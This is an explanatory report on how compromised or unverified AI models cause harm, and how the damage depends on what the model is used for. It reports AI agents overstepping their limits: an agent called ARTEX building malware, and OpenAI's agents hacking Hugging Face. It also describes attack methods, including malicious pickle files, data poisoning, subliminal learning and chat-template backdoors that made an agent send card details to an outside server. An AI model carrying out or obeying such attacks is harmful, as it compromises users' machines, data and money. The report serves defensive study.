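# How the risks of a compromised or unverified AI model depend on what the model is used for

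## Where deployed models come from and what can be unknown about them

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour is learned from data rather than written line by line. Its developer supplies a design and a large body of data, and a training process adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Large language models, which read and write text, have billions of weights. Training one from scratch takes more computing power, data and skill than most organisations have, so they adapt a model that someone else trained or run it as it is. The model may pass through several other firms and individuals before it reaches its eventual user, and each can alter it. *Sentry* (2025) calls the whole sequence, from collecting data to running the finished service, the machine learning supply chain.

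Model provenance is the record of who made a model, which earlier model and data they used, and who has changed or handled it since. For many models in use, that record is sparse. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. The same fault may spoil a marketing draft at one company and delete files at another.

Many developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, usually from a model hub (a public site that stores models), and run it. The main hub is Hugging Face, whose index, Hugging Face's *Models*, listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. In the first seven months of 2026, when the total approached three million, 1.5% of the models accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's summer report. Client software labelled as an AI agent created about one in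 seven of the site's new repositories (project folders) in September, according to a similar article on the autumn report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). That month the chip maker Nvidia announced that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Nvidia says more than 200,000 companies rely on the site to deploy AI, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*.

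### One model's route to a product

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, was near the top of Hugging Face's trending list in October 2026. Its entries on that list show several steps a model can go through after release.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from an industry body, notes that different teams within a developer typically handle initial training, later adjustment and deployment, and that the model sits in separate storage between these stages. Anyone who can write to that storage can change the weights. Outsiders can also have some influence by planting text on web pages that the developer later collects as training data. The developer releases the model as a set of weight files, some configuration files and usually a model card, a document that describes the model's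 purpose, training, test results and limits. The training data is rarely included. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI and found that none included the data recipe that the definition asks for. Someone who downloads a model may therefore have no way to tell what it was trained on, even with all the weights.

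Next, someone adapts the model. Their starting point is called the base model, and fine-tuning is further training that fits it to a task, such as answering insurance questions. A fine-tuner can change any behaviour, deliberately or through carelessness, and the result may become the base for somebody else's model. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) used a July 2025 snapshot of the hub, with about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models. The links cover fine-tuning, merging, compression and adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the US open models above 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese models, so the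 last publisher's nationality may reveal little about where the weights came from. Whoever receives the model next learns its ancestry mainly from a metadata tag that names the base model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, rebuilt family trees from these tags, a method that works only as far as uploaders fill them in truthfully.

The DeepSeek model has 763 billion weights by the hub's count, far too many for an ordinary computer, so third parties shrink such models by quantization. In the popular GGUF file format, the compressing software divides the weights into blocks, chooses a scale for each block, and replaces each weight with a whole-number code, often using four bits instead of the original sixteen. When the model runs, each weight is approximately scale × code. Many users run only a compressed copy. DeepSeek's own upload showed about 117,000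 downloads in October, while ISTA-DASLab's compressed version showed 1.38 million.

Whoever makes the compressed copy could also alter the model, and the next party has little information for checking it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, audited 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories, from 61 publishers, and found none with enough recorded information for an outsider to rebuild the compressed file exactly. No publisher had recorded the full build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings), and small differences there can change the resulting bytes. The audit shows poor record keeping and no sign of tampering. Once Liu and Tsai supplied two settings that the model cards omitted, they rebuilt seven of eight files from four repositories bit for bit. Even identifying which models are compressed can take guesswork. The hub has no single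 flag for compression, so *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models, inferred it from names and tags.

Anyone with an account can then upload a copy under a new name. The October list also included versions of the DeepSeek model labelled "uncensored" and "abliterated", terms for models that someone has tried to stop from refusing requests. Some uploads on hubs contain malicious files. The uploader can also edit the smaller files distributed with the weights, including the chat template, a script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives.

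In model signing, a publisher attaches a cryptographic signature that shows who published a file and that it has not changed since. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool that does this for models of any format and size. The signature protects only the files the publisher includes, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that templates and configuration files are often left out. Nor does a signature show that a compressed copy is faithful to the original. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest publisher can validly sign a tampered copy.

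Another aid is the AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, data and software in an AI system. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) automatically generated these lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The lists had all the structural fields the format requires, but the information that would come from a model card, such as a model's limitations and responsible use, was sparse or missing. The hub's security also matters. Yildirim reports that in July 2026 OpenAI admitted its agents had hacked into Hugging Face's systems.

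A hosting company may load the copy onto its own machines and sell access to it over the internet. Its staff can swap in a different version, compress the model again, add hidden instructions, or read what customers type. Customers see a model name, a price and the text the model returns. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists the insider or operator as a separate type of attacker, with access to logs, prompts, model versions and deployment settings.

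Last, a software firm builds the model into a product, adding its own instructions, filters and perhaps a search over company documents. By this point the model's origin is often hard to trace. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) found that most public apps on Hugging Face carry no structured link to any model or dataset, and a commercial product may not name its base model. Nguyen and colleagues traced the spread of one small sentiment classifier that a security database had flagged as unsafe to load. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and they found it in 449 code repositories, 24 fine-tuned descendants and 82 public apps. They also extracted recurring code patterns for flagged models generally, and found no sign in them that developers checked provenance.

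### Compromised, unverified, or merely unwelcome

A compromised model, as the term is used here, is one that someone has deliberately altered, in its files, weights or settings, to do harm. Doubtful origin alone does not make a model compromised, although people often use the word that way. The alteration may be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen word, phrase or situation, called the trigger. Researchers usually measure such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. An attack can happen before the developer releases the model. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and Maruseac, 2025) lists both replacing a model with something malicious and training on poisoned data among the risks of open models. If someone has poisoned the data, the developer's genuine, correctly signed release is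 already compromised.

A model is unverified if its user has not established its origin or integrity. The term describes what the user knows, so an unverified model may still be sound. All 198 compressed models in Liu and Tsai's audit could be faithful copies, but a user who relies on the published record cannot confirm it. The same file can be verified for a bank that traced it to the developer and compared the bytes, but unverified for a start-up that downloaded it from the first search result.

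A model can also suit its user badly even when it is exactly what its developer meant to release. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that models inherit the properties of their training data, including biases, factual errors and security vulnerabilities. A developer may also have trained its model to avoid subjects that its government censors, or done so little safety training that a simple request gets around it. None of these problems involves an attacker, and a flawless provenance record would do little more than tell the user who made the model. It is more useful to test for the unwanted property, then retrain the model or choose another if the test finds it.

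Some cases don't fit neatly into these descriptions. The "uncensored" copies on Hugging Face are deliberate alterations, but their publishers label them openly and the people who download them presumably want the change, so they do not count as compromised. The same file might well count as compromised if it were published under the original model's name. A developer that trains a political slant into its model on a government's instructions is a harder case. Its users could reasonably call that a policy or an attack, and they could not determine which it is by examining the weights.

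### Why weights are harder to inspect than code

A programmer who distrusts ordinary software can read its source code, if it is available, and point to the lines that do something wrong, although people do miss malicious code. The programmer can also rebuild the program and compare the result with the copy they received. Liu and Tsai cite the Debian operating system, where continuous tests reproduce more than 96% of packages exactly.

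Neither method works well for a trained model. The code that runs the model is short and readable, but the model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are tables of numbers without names or comments. A reviewer cannot check what a single weight means, because what the model has learned is spread over an enormous number of weights acting together. Rebuilding the model would require the training data, which developers rarely release, and a training run that few could afford.

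Most users can only test a model's behaviour, and these tests can easily miss a backdoor. Suppose an attacker produces a modified version of a model that gives the same outputs as the original whenever the trigger is absent. Any test set without the trigger will then give both models the same score, however long the test. Real backdoored models match the original only approximately, but often closely enough to escape notice. The Coalition for Secure AI says that advanced backdoors can remain undetectable in standard quality assessments. Testers also can't try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words already allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and a trigger may equally be a date, a topic or a customer's name. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a model, even though it is good evidence that the model is capable.

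### Downloading weights and calling a service

An organisation that downloads a model's weights has a fixed file. It can compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and use it later to check that it is still running the same file. It can also test the model for as long as it likes, cut it off from the internet, and keep its own data in-house. But it does not know everything that happened to the model before the download, it often has no supplier to ask, and it must do all the checking itself.

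With a hosted service, the user sends text to a provider and receives an answer. If the provider is also the developer, this removes independent fine-tuners, compressors and re-uploaders from the chain. A firm with no security staff may benefit more from that than from access to model files, which it would never inspect. But the customer sees neither the weights nor the template, sends its data to another company, and cannot easily tell whether today's model is the one it tested last month. A single product name may also cover more than one model. Mozilla notes that a widely used performance index scores two leading closed models, Fable 5 and Sol, as deployed systems with fallbacks.

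Customers who use a provider's service must also follow its rules. Yildirim reports that while responding to the July attack, Hugging Face found that closed models would not work because of their cybersecurity restrictions, so it used a Chinese open model instead. A customer who rents an open-weight model from an independent host faces the unknowns of both open weights and hosted services. The weights are public, but the customer has to trust that the host is actually running them.

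### Four uses

How much harm these unknowns can cause depends largely on the model's authority, meaning what its output can change before a person approves it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous where the model can write to a database. Content tools draft text, images or summaries, which a person usually looks at before anything else happens. Classification and scoring tools sort or rank things such as job applications, payments or social media posts, and other software often acts on the results without anyone reviewing individual cases. Code generators write software, which can stay in use long after its owner has switched to a different model. Agents are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by making tool calls, which are requests to act on other systems, such as by running a command, querying a database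 or sending a message.

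## How a compromised model causes harm when loaded and when used

Some compromised models can cause harm when they are loaded, before they produce any output. A model arrives as a set of files, and opening certain kinds of file can run a program that an attacker has put inside. That program gets whatever access the host machine allows, and the harm hardly depends on whether the model was meant to write adverts or approve payments. Other compromised models load normally and work as expected until a particular word or situation comes up. They cause harm through the text they produce, so the harm depends on what the surrounding application does with that text.

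### Files that run a program when opened

A developer has to save a model to a file before sharing it. Many do this with pickle, a part of the Python programming language that can save almost any object. A pickle file holds a series of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out in order when someone loads the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of instruction that attackers can misuse. One fetches a function from the software on the user's machine, another runs a function with inputs stored in the file, and a third changes an object that already exists. Legitimate files need these instructions to rebuild the more complicated parts of a model. A malicious file uses them to fetch and run a function that executes operating-system commands. Python is working as designed when this happens, and the attacker's program starts before the model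 processes any input.

Safer formats leave out the instructions. A Safetensors file holds arrays of numbers with their names and dimensions, which the loading software only has to copy into memory. GGUF, the compressed format described earlier, also limits a file to set kinds of data, although one of these is the chat template, which carries its own risks. Pickle is still in use, however. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month. Part of the reason may be that the obvious fix, a restricted loader, also blocks harmless models. Such a loader opens a pickle file but refuses any function that is not on an approved list. In one test that Qin and colleagues cite,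 it rejected 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of the 51 that belonged to YOLO, a family of image-recognition models.

A compromised model can also cause harm through custom code. When a model has a design that the standard loading software doesn't recognise, its publisher can supply Python code to build it. The user has to allow this by switching on a setting, called trust_remote_code in Hugging Face's libraries, and the code then runs with the user's permissions. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, call this a critical security concern on hubs such as Hugging Face and the Chinese platform ModelScope. A safe weight format doesn't protect against it, because the code comes in a separate file and can run before the software reads any weights.

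A malicious model repository can cause harm without containing any model weights. In autumn 2026 the firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face, from seven accounts, that posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 model. The most popular one contained no model, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). Its code installed a program that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's hardware and disguised it as a Linux system process. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Hugging Face's automatic scanners checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and missed harmful behaviour in ordinary Python code. The platforms removed the first set of accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

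The fake Qwen2 models had more than 32,000 downloads in total, including 28,412 for the one that contained no model. Downloads are a poor measure of infections because the code runs only if someone loads the files and allows it to run, and a single machine can download the files many times. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, which suggests a fairly small operation. Its researchers also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had intervened.

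The security firm JFrog found fake models published on Hugging Face on 24 November and judged, with high confidence, that they were the work of an AI agent called ARTEX, which was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the first fake, which was labelled as a version of Meta's Llama and contained a program for stealing passwords and access tokens. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had built it and posted the agent's own access key and database password to Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account published a second fake, which had no weights, and the site showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had sent back data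 from a real victim.

The first ARTEX fake is a useful test of current defaults because it combined malicious custom code, two malicious pickle files and a chat template written to break out of the software that processes it. According to ThreatRoundup, recent versions of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, block the pickle files unless the user changes a setting, and Hugging Face's Transformers library stops the template attack by running templates in a restricted environment. Some servers process templates without that restriction. The custom code would still run for anyone who allowed it.

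Keeping custom code switched off is therefore sensible, but it relies on the loading software having no flaws. In June 2026 Pluto disclosed one in Transformers. A malicious configuration file could run code during a routine load even when the user had forbidden custom code, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026). The following month another firm, Zafran Security, published flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, explains that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. In one of the flaws, an attacker could change the configuration between two requests about 0.3 seconds apart, so the library checked a harmless version and loaded a malicious one. An attacker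 would need luck to hit that gap for any one user, but could expect to catch a few downloads by briefly changing a popular repository. Hugging Face had fixed the Diffusers flaws in May.

None of these attacks depended much on what the model was supposed to do. The people behind the Qwen2 fakes wanted servers with graphics cards, and the ARTEX program looked for secrets stored on machines that serve models. Both would have worked as well if the fakes had claimed to translate menus or detect fraud. The damage depends on which passwords the host machine stores, which networks it can reach and who else uses it. An engineer who first opens an unfamiliar model on an isolated machine with no passwords and no internet access risks far less than one who opens it on the company's main server. Isolation has limits, since a later version of the Qwen2 attack could break out of its container, a common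 way of separating programs on a server, and take over the host machine.

A model's purpose has some indirect influence, because a model that scores payments probably runs near the systems that store payment records. But a company can also run its least important AI tool on the same server as its customer database, and for this kind of attack the tool then deserves as much care as the database.

### Flagged models and actual attacks

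Security scanners flag many models because opening them could run code. In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues at Adelaide University traced such models to the software that uses them. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged by January 2026. They found the names of 3,757 of these (22.1%) in code from 5,040 GitHub repositories, and 1,239 apps on Hugging Face that referred to at least one flagged model.

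A model's name in a program is weak evidence that anyone runs the model. The model named most often was a Hugging Face test file, which developers mainly use in automated tests. Nguyen and colleagues therefore examined 1,156 Python files, excluding test code, and traced each flagged name from where it was written to the function that downloaded or opened the model. Some files passed the name straight to that function, while others passed it through variables, helper functions or an "if" condition first. Those conditions checked practical matters, such as whether a copy was already on the disk, and none of the patterns included a step that checked where the model came from.

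Nguyen and colleagues then looked for cases where a program opened a flagged model in a way that would let the flagged problem occur, and found 553. Nearly all involved pickle and similar formats. In 272 of those, the programmer had called a loading function that offered no safeguard. In another 261, the programmer had left out or switched off an available safeguard. These figures suggest that programmers often don't see the warnings on a model's page, or don't act on them. However, the researchers only read the code and did not run the programs to see what would happen.

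The sentiment classifier mentioned earlier is their main example. It labels text as positive, negative or neutral, and a wrong label would rarely hurt anyone. The scanner flagged it because its pickle file could run code on the machine that opened it. Only four of its 24 fine-tuned descendants had moved from the older file type to Safetensors. Five of the code repositories that used the classifier also distributed ready-to-run packages containing it. A malicious file at the start of this chain could therefore reach many computers, even though the classifier's own mistakes would do little harm. Nguyen and colleagues write that the scanner had confirmed the file as malicious, but they call the route to an attack plausible and report no victim.

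Scanners also raise many false alarms. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the pickle files that Qin and colleagues examined. It had labelled 21 of these "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues classed all 21 as benign. They also ran PickleScan, one of the tools that Hugging Face uses, on 706 harmless files, including those 21, and it wrongly flagged 177 (25.1%). The two studies used different scanners and samples, so we cannot use this rate to estimate how many of the 16,977 flags are mistaken, but it is a good reason to treat those flags as a list of models that need checking. Scanners of this sort search for dangerous instructions in files, and Nguyen and colleagues note that theirs did not cover poisoned training data.

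### Behaviour learned from poisoned data

An attacker can poison a model by adding examples to its training data that pair a trigger with the behaviour they want. Training then adjusts the weights to reproduce that pairing along with everything else in the data. The result is an ordinary set of weights, which the developer can save in even the safest file format.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison a model of every size they tested. They trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and increased the training data with model size, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The poison worked about as well on the largest model, even though it made up a much smaller share of the data. Researchers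 had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would have protected large models because the attacker would have to plant more documents as training sets grew.

One likely explanation is that an unusual trigger appears almost nowhere outside the poisoned documents, so even billions of ordinary documents contain nothing that contradicts what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues also varied the ratio of poisoned to clean text and how they spread the poison through the data, and found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

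Writing 250 web pages is easy, but getting them into a particular developer's training set is harder, because developers filter and remove duplicates from what they collect, and an outsider rarely knows which pages they will keep. The main experiments also only taught the model to produce gibberish when it met the trigger. Teaching a model to write subtly unsafe code, and only for one customer, may take more examples. Leading models also have far more than 13 billion weights, and developers train them further before release, although some backdoors survive that training. In the experiments, however, a larger training set did not dilute the poison enough to make it harmless.

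A model can also pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers, then used the lists to fine-tune a "student" that started from the same base model. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose owls far more often than before. Number lists from a teacher that had become generally harmful through bad training also made the student more likely to give harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

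The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose both models begin with the same weights and training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's output on some input then differs from the student's by roughly JΔ. If the student learns to copy that output by minimizing squared error, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this direction and Δ is ‖JΔ‖², the squared length of JΔ, which is never negative. So the first small step moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it is, whatever the input was about. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a single small step. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because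 its J is different.

This attack has only been demonstrated in the laboratory. It would also require a victim to train a matching base model on the attacker's data, though matches are not rare because so many models descend from families such as Qwen. The larger problem is that a resulting fault is hard to trace. A reviewer who reads every line of the training data finds only numbers, and the base-model tags on Hugging Face don't have to mention the teacher model.

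### Altered chat templates

An attacker can also change a model's behaviour without touching its weights, by editing the chat template, a small program that can contain conditions. In a GGUF model, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. Most users either think of it as formatting or don't think about it.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which someone downloads a model, edits its chat template and uploads the file again. If the user's latest message contains the trigger, the altered template adds a hidden instruction before the text that the original template would produce. Otherwise, it produces the same text as the original. The user doesn't see the template's output in either case. The hidden instruction comes before those of the application's owner, in a position that models learn to give great weight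 to. The change takes fewer than ten lines, and some templates are hundreds of lines long.

A backdoor in the template is even harder to detect than one in the weights, which a careful comparison with the original model might reveal. When the trigger is absent, the altered template gives the same weights exactly the same text as the original template would, so a comparison would find no difference.

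Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. In one experiment, a hidden instruction told the models to give wrong but plausible answers to factual questions. They asked each model 500 questions under four conditions, with the original or altered template and with or without the trigger. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no trigger. It barely changed with only the trigger or only the altered template, but fell to 14.8% with both. The wrong answers were fluent and easy to believe. For example, one model wrote that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when his father had wanted him to become a priest.

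In a second experiment, the models had to insert a web address chosen by the attacker into their answers. On average, they did so 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was in text that a web page would not display, and 67% when it was in code. They did so only when both the backdoor and its trigger were present. The attack worked about equally well in four popular programs for running models, because all four process the template before the model starts.

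Greater capability did not generally protect models from the attack. The Llama model with 70 billion weights answered only 0.2% of triggered questions correctly. Fogel and colleagues argue that the attack works because models are good at following instructions, so training that makes them more helpful may also make them easier to misuse this way.

The same method had more serious results when the model could take actions. In one demonstration, a web-browsing agent was asked to buy two items from a mock shop. The altered template added its instruction when the payment form appeared, so the user did not need to type anything unusual. In all four trials that reached the form, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as normal. It sent nothing in three trials that did not involve a checkout. In another demonstration,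 a coding agent built a working web application and added a link to the attacker's script without mentioning it in its description of the work. The script then ran in visitors' browsers.

Results varied more in larger tests. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the attack succeeded 60.9% of the time with a model from Mistral and 68.9% with an open model from OpenAI, but only 19.2% with one from Qwen. Fogel and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the Qwen model's long reasoning, in which it often ran out of space or focused on the user's request, and they don't regard this as a safety feature. On a second set of tasks, the Mistral model chose the attacker's tool 83% of the time. The OpenAI model chose it 33.5% of the time, up from 17.2% without the attack, so the template didn't cause all of its failures.

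Defences that screen incoming documents and tool results made little difference, because the instruction never passes through them. One defence did cut the Mistral model's rate to 36.2% on the second set of tasks, but it also left the agent unable to complete any of its legitimate tasks.

These rates apply once the trigger appears, and in most of the tests the researchers supplied it themselves. An attacker has to guess what users will write, and choose between a rare phrase that few people will ever use and a common one that people may soon notice. The fault is also unusually easy to remove. The weights are sound, so restoring the developer's original template repairs the model, whereas poisoned weights may need retraining or replacement. But the user first has to suspect the template. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded their altered files to Hugging Face, the site's automatic scans did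 not flag them.

### Malicious models in circulation

By November 2026 attackers were using altered templates outside the laboratory. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, done for the security project Malspark. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two separate campaigns, with 2,428 downloads in total. The title counts each download as a victim, but Düzgün notes that fewer people may have been affected.

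The larger campaign consisted of two "uncensored" models with 1,946 downloads. At the end of each file, the attacker had added a Windows program that lets a stranger control the computer remotely. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts listed in the file's header, so it skipped the extra program and the model worked normally. (The standard loader for Safetensors refuses files with unlisted data at the end.) On 26 November the attacker changed the templates so that the model would begin its answers with a command for the user to copy, which would extract and start the hidden program. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) points out that people who had downloaded the files earlier had the program but not the new template.

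This attack uses both the file and the model's behaviour. The file contains the harmful program, but loading the model does not start it, so the model's output has to persuade someone to run it. The risk therefore depends, again, on the application. A hobbyist chatting with the model might well run a command that the chat seems to recommend. In a tool that only sorts messages into folders, the same text would probably just cause an error.

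The other campaign targeted coding agents with three models, which had 482 downloads in total. When a user's message contained a very common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to download a script from the internet and run it. A model in a plain chat window could not do this and could at most write something odd, but a coding agent with permission to run commands could download and run the script on its owner's machine. The method closely resembles the one that Fogel and colleagues had tested on agents. Düzgün's report does not establish whether any agent ran the script.

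Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German article. Ollama, another site that distributes models, still offered a file identical to one of the five that day, and it had been downloaded 173 times there. Disabling the repositories did not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

Five malicious models in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000, is far fewer than the 16,977 flagged models in the Adelaide study, but the two counts measure different things. Most of the flags that Nguyen and colleagues examined in use were on files that could run code when opened, and many such files are probably harmless. Düzgün looked for actual attacks, but only in GGUF files. The fake Qwen2 models and the ARTEX models relied mainly on custom code, so a search of GGUF files would have missed them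 even if they had all still been online.

Ranking these cases by downloads gives yet another order. The flagged sentiment classifier had more than 655,000 downloads, the Qwen2 fakes about 32,000 and Malspark's five models 2,428, but the evidence of an attack is weakest for the classifier. There is no comparable count for backdoors in the weights themselves, because none of these searches would detect a poisoned model in a safe format with its original template and no custom code.

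## Why the same fault does more damage in some applications than in others

Suppose two companies use the same backdoored model to check suppliers' invoices. When an invoice contains a certain reference code, the model marks it as matching a genuine order, even if nobody ordered anything. At the first company, a clerk looks up the order before paying, finds nothing and rejects the invoice, so the company loses only a few minutes of the clerk's time. At the second, payment software sends the money based on the model's answer alone, and the company loses the full amount of the invoice.

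### From a bad output to its effect

A fault can do more damage when the model has more authority to act. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, separates the actions an agent can take, which depend on its tools and permissions, from how freely it can choose its own steps. An agent that can only read a database can't alter the records, whatever its weights contain, though it could still leak them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that model outputs now often feed into plans and tool calls, where a harmful action may happen before anyone reviews it.

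Human review helps only if the reviewer can recognise the fault. The clerk can do so because the company keeps its own list of orders, and without that list would have no reason to doubt the model's answer. An editor would notice gibberish at once but might well miss a wrong date. If a fault looks like one of the model's ordinary mistakes, people may not suspect tampering.

People also tend to check less as the work gets harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and found signs of human involvement in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, where a fault is probably harder to spot. In Anthropic's coding tool, new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced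 users also interrupted the agent more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring, but an interruption does little good if the harmful step has already finished. These figures are estimates, since Anthropic's Claude model classified the calls and could not see any checks customers made later.

Applications also differ in how long a fault does harm and when the harm starts. A bad summary does no more harm once someone deletes it, but a flaw in a program can remain for as long as the program runs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks in which a malicious document corrupts an agent's memory and changes its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session.

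One bad output can have many effects. In an example from IMDA, an agent invents an inventory figure, which causes later steps to order far too much or too little. At the second company, the payment software might add the fake supplier to its approved list, and later invoices from that supplier would then go through even without the trigger.

A fault does less damage when its effects are easy to undo. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can be rescheduled after a mistake, with one that sends emails to people outside the organisation. Only 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, but Anthropic warns that such averages can hide the riskiest deployments. Even when an action is reversible, someone has to notice the mistake in time. A company may be able to recall a bank transfer within hours but not a month later.

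Finally, the risk depends on whether an outsider can supply the trigger. Anyone can send a company an invoice, so an attacker who knows the trigger for a model that processes invoices can use it at any time. A model that only summarises internal meetings is harder to reach, because the attacker would need help from an insider or a trigger so common that employees will use it by accident.

### A simple estimate

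NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency, defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. For a backdoored model, the likelihood part can be written as:

Expected harmful effects per day = requests × share containing the trigger × attack success rate × (1 − share caught by checks)

Multiplying the result by the average loss per effect gives the expected loss per day.

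As an illustration with invented figures, take a model that handles 100,000 requests a day. One request in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the attack works 90% of the time. The model then produces 100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9 = 9 bad outputs a day. What follows depends on the application:

| Use | Share caught | Harmful effects per day | Total after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that editors check | 80% | 1.8 published errors | 54 |
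| Code that programmers review | 50% | 4.5 new flaws | 135, if nobody repairs any |
| Agent that acts unchecked | 0% | 9 harmful actions | 270 |

These figures count harmful effects, and the financial losses could rank in the opposite order. If the articles give advice on drug doses, each error might cost $10,000, for an expected loss of $18,000 a day. If the agent only moves meetings, each bad action might cost $5, for an expected loss of $45 a day. The articles would then cause 400 times the loss with a fifth as many harmful effects.

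The number of flaws in the code also depends on repairs. If programmers find and fix 5% of the existing flaws each day, there are about 71 after 30 days, and the number eventually levels off at 90, when they fix as many each day as the model adds.

The formula also leaves out the value of a warning. If nine bad articles reach the editors and each has an independent 80% chance of being caught, the chance that all nine get through is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The editors would almost certainly see the fault on the first day, and could withdraw the model if they realised what it was. But they might just correct the text and carry on, because they correct the model's mistakes every day. Nobody gets such a warning from an agent that acts unchecked, so its fault may last much longer.

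### When an attacker chooses the moment

An average is a reasonable guide to expected losses when triggers turn up by accident, but an attacker can choose the most valuable request. Suppose each of the nine bad outputs approves a false payment of $200. Without checks, the expected loss is $1,800 a day. An attacker who knows the trigger could instead put it in a single invoice for $400,000. With the same 90% success rate, the expected loss from that request is $360,000.

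Attackers can also adapt to the checks. IMDA gives the example of an agent that needs human approval only for payments above a set amount. If the limit is $10,000, an attacker can send forty invoices for $9,900 each. A test on ordinary payments might show that reviewers catch most errors, measured by dollar value, but the company would learn little from it about an attacker who stays under the limit.

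A low attack success rate gives little protection if the attacker can try again. An attack that works one time in five has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. Failed attempts may reveal the attack, but only if someone looks at them.

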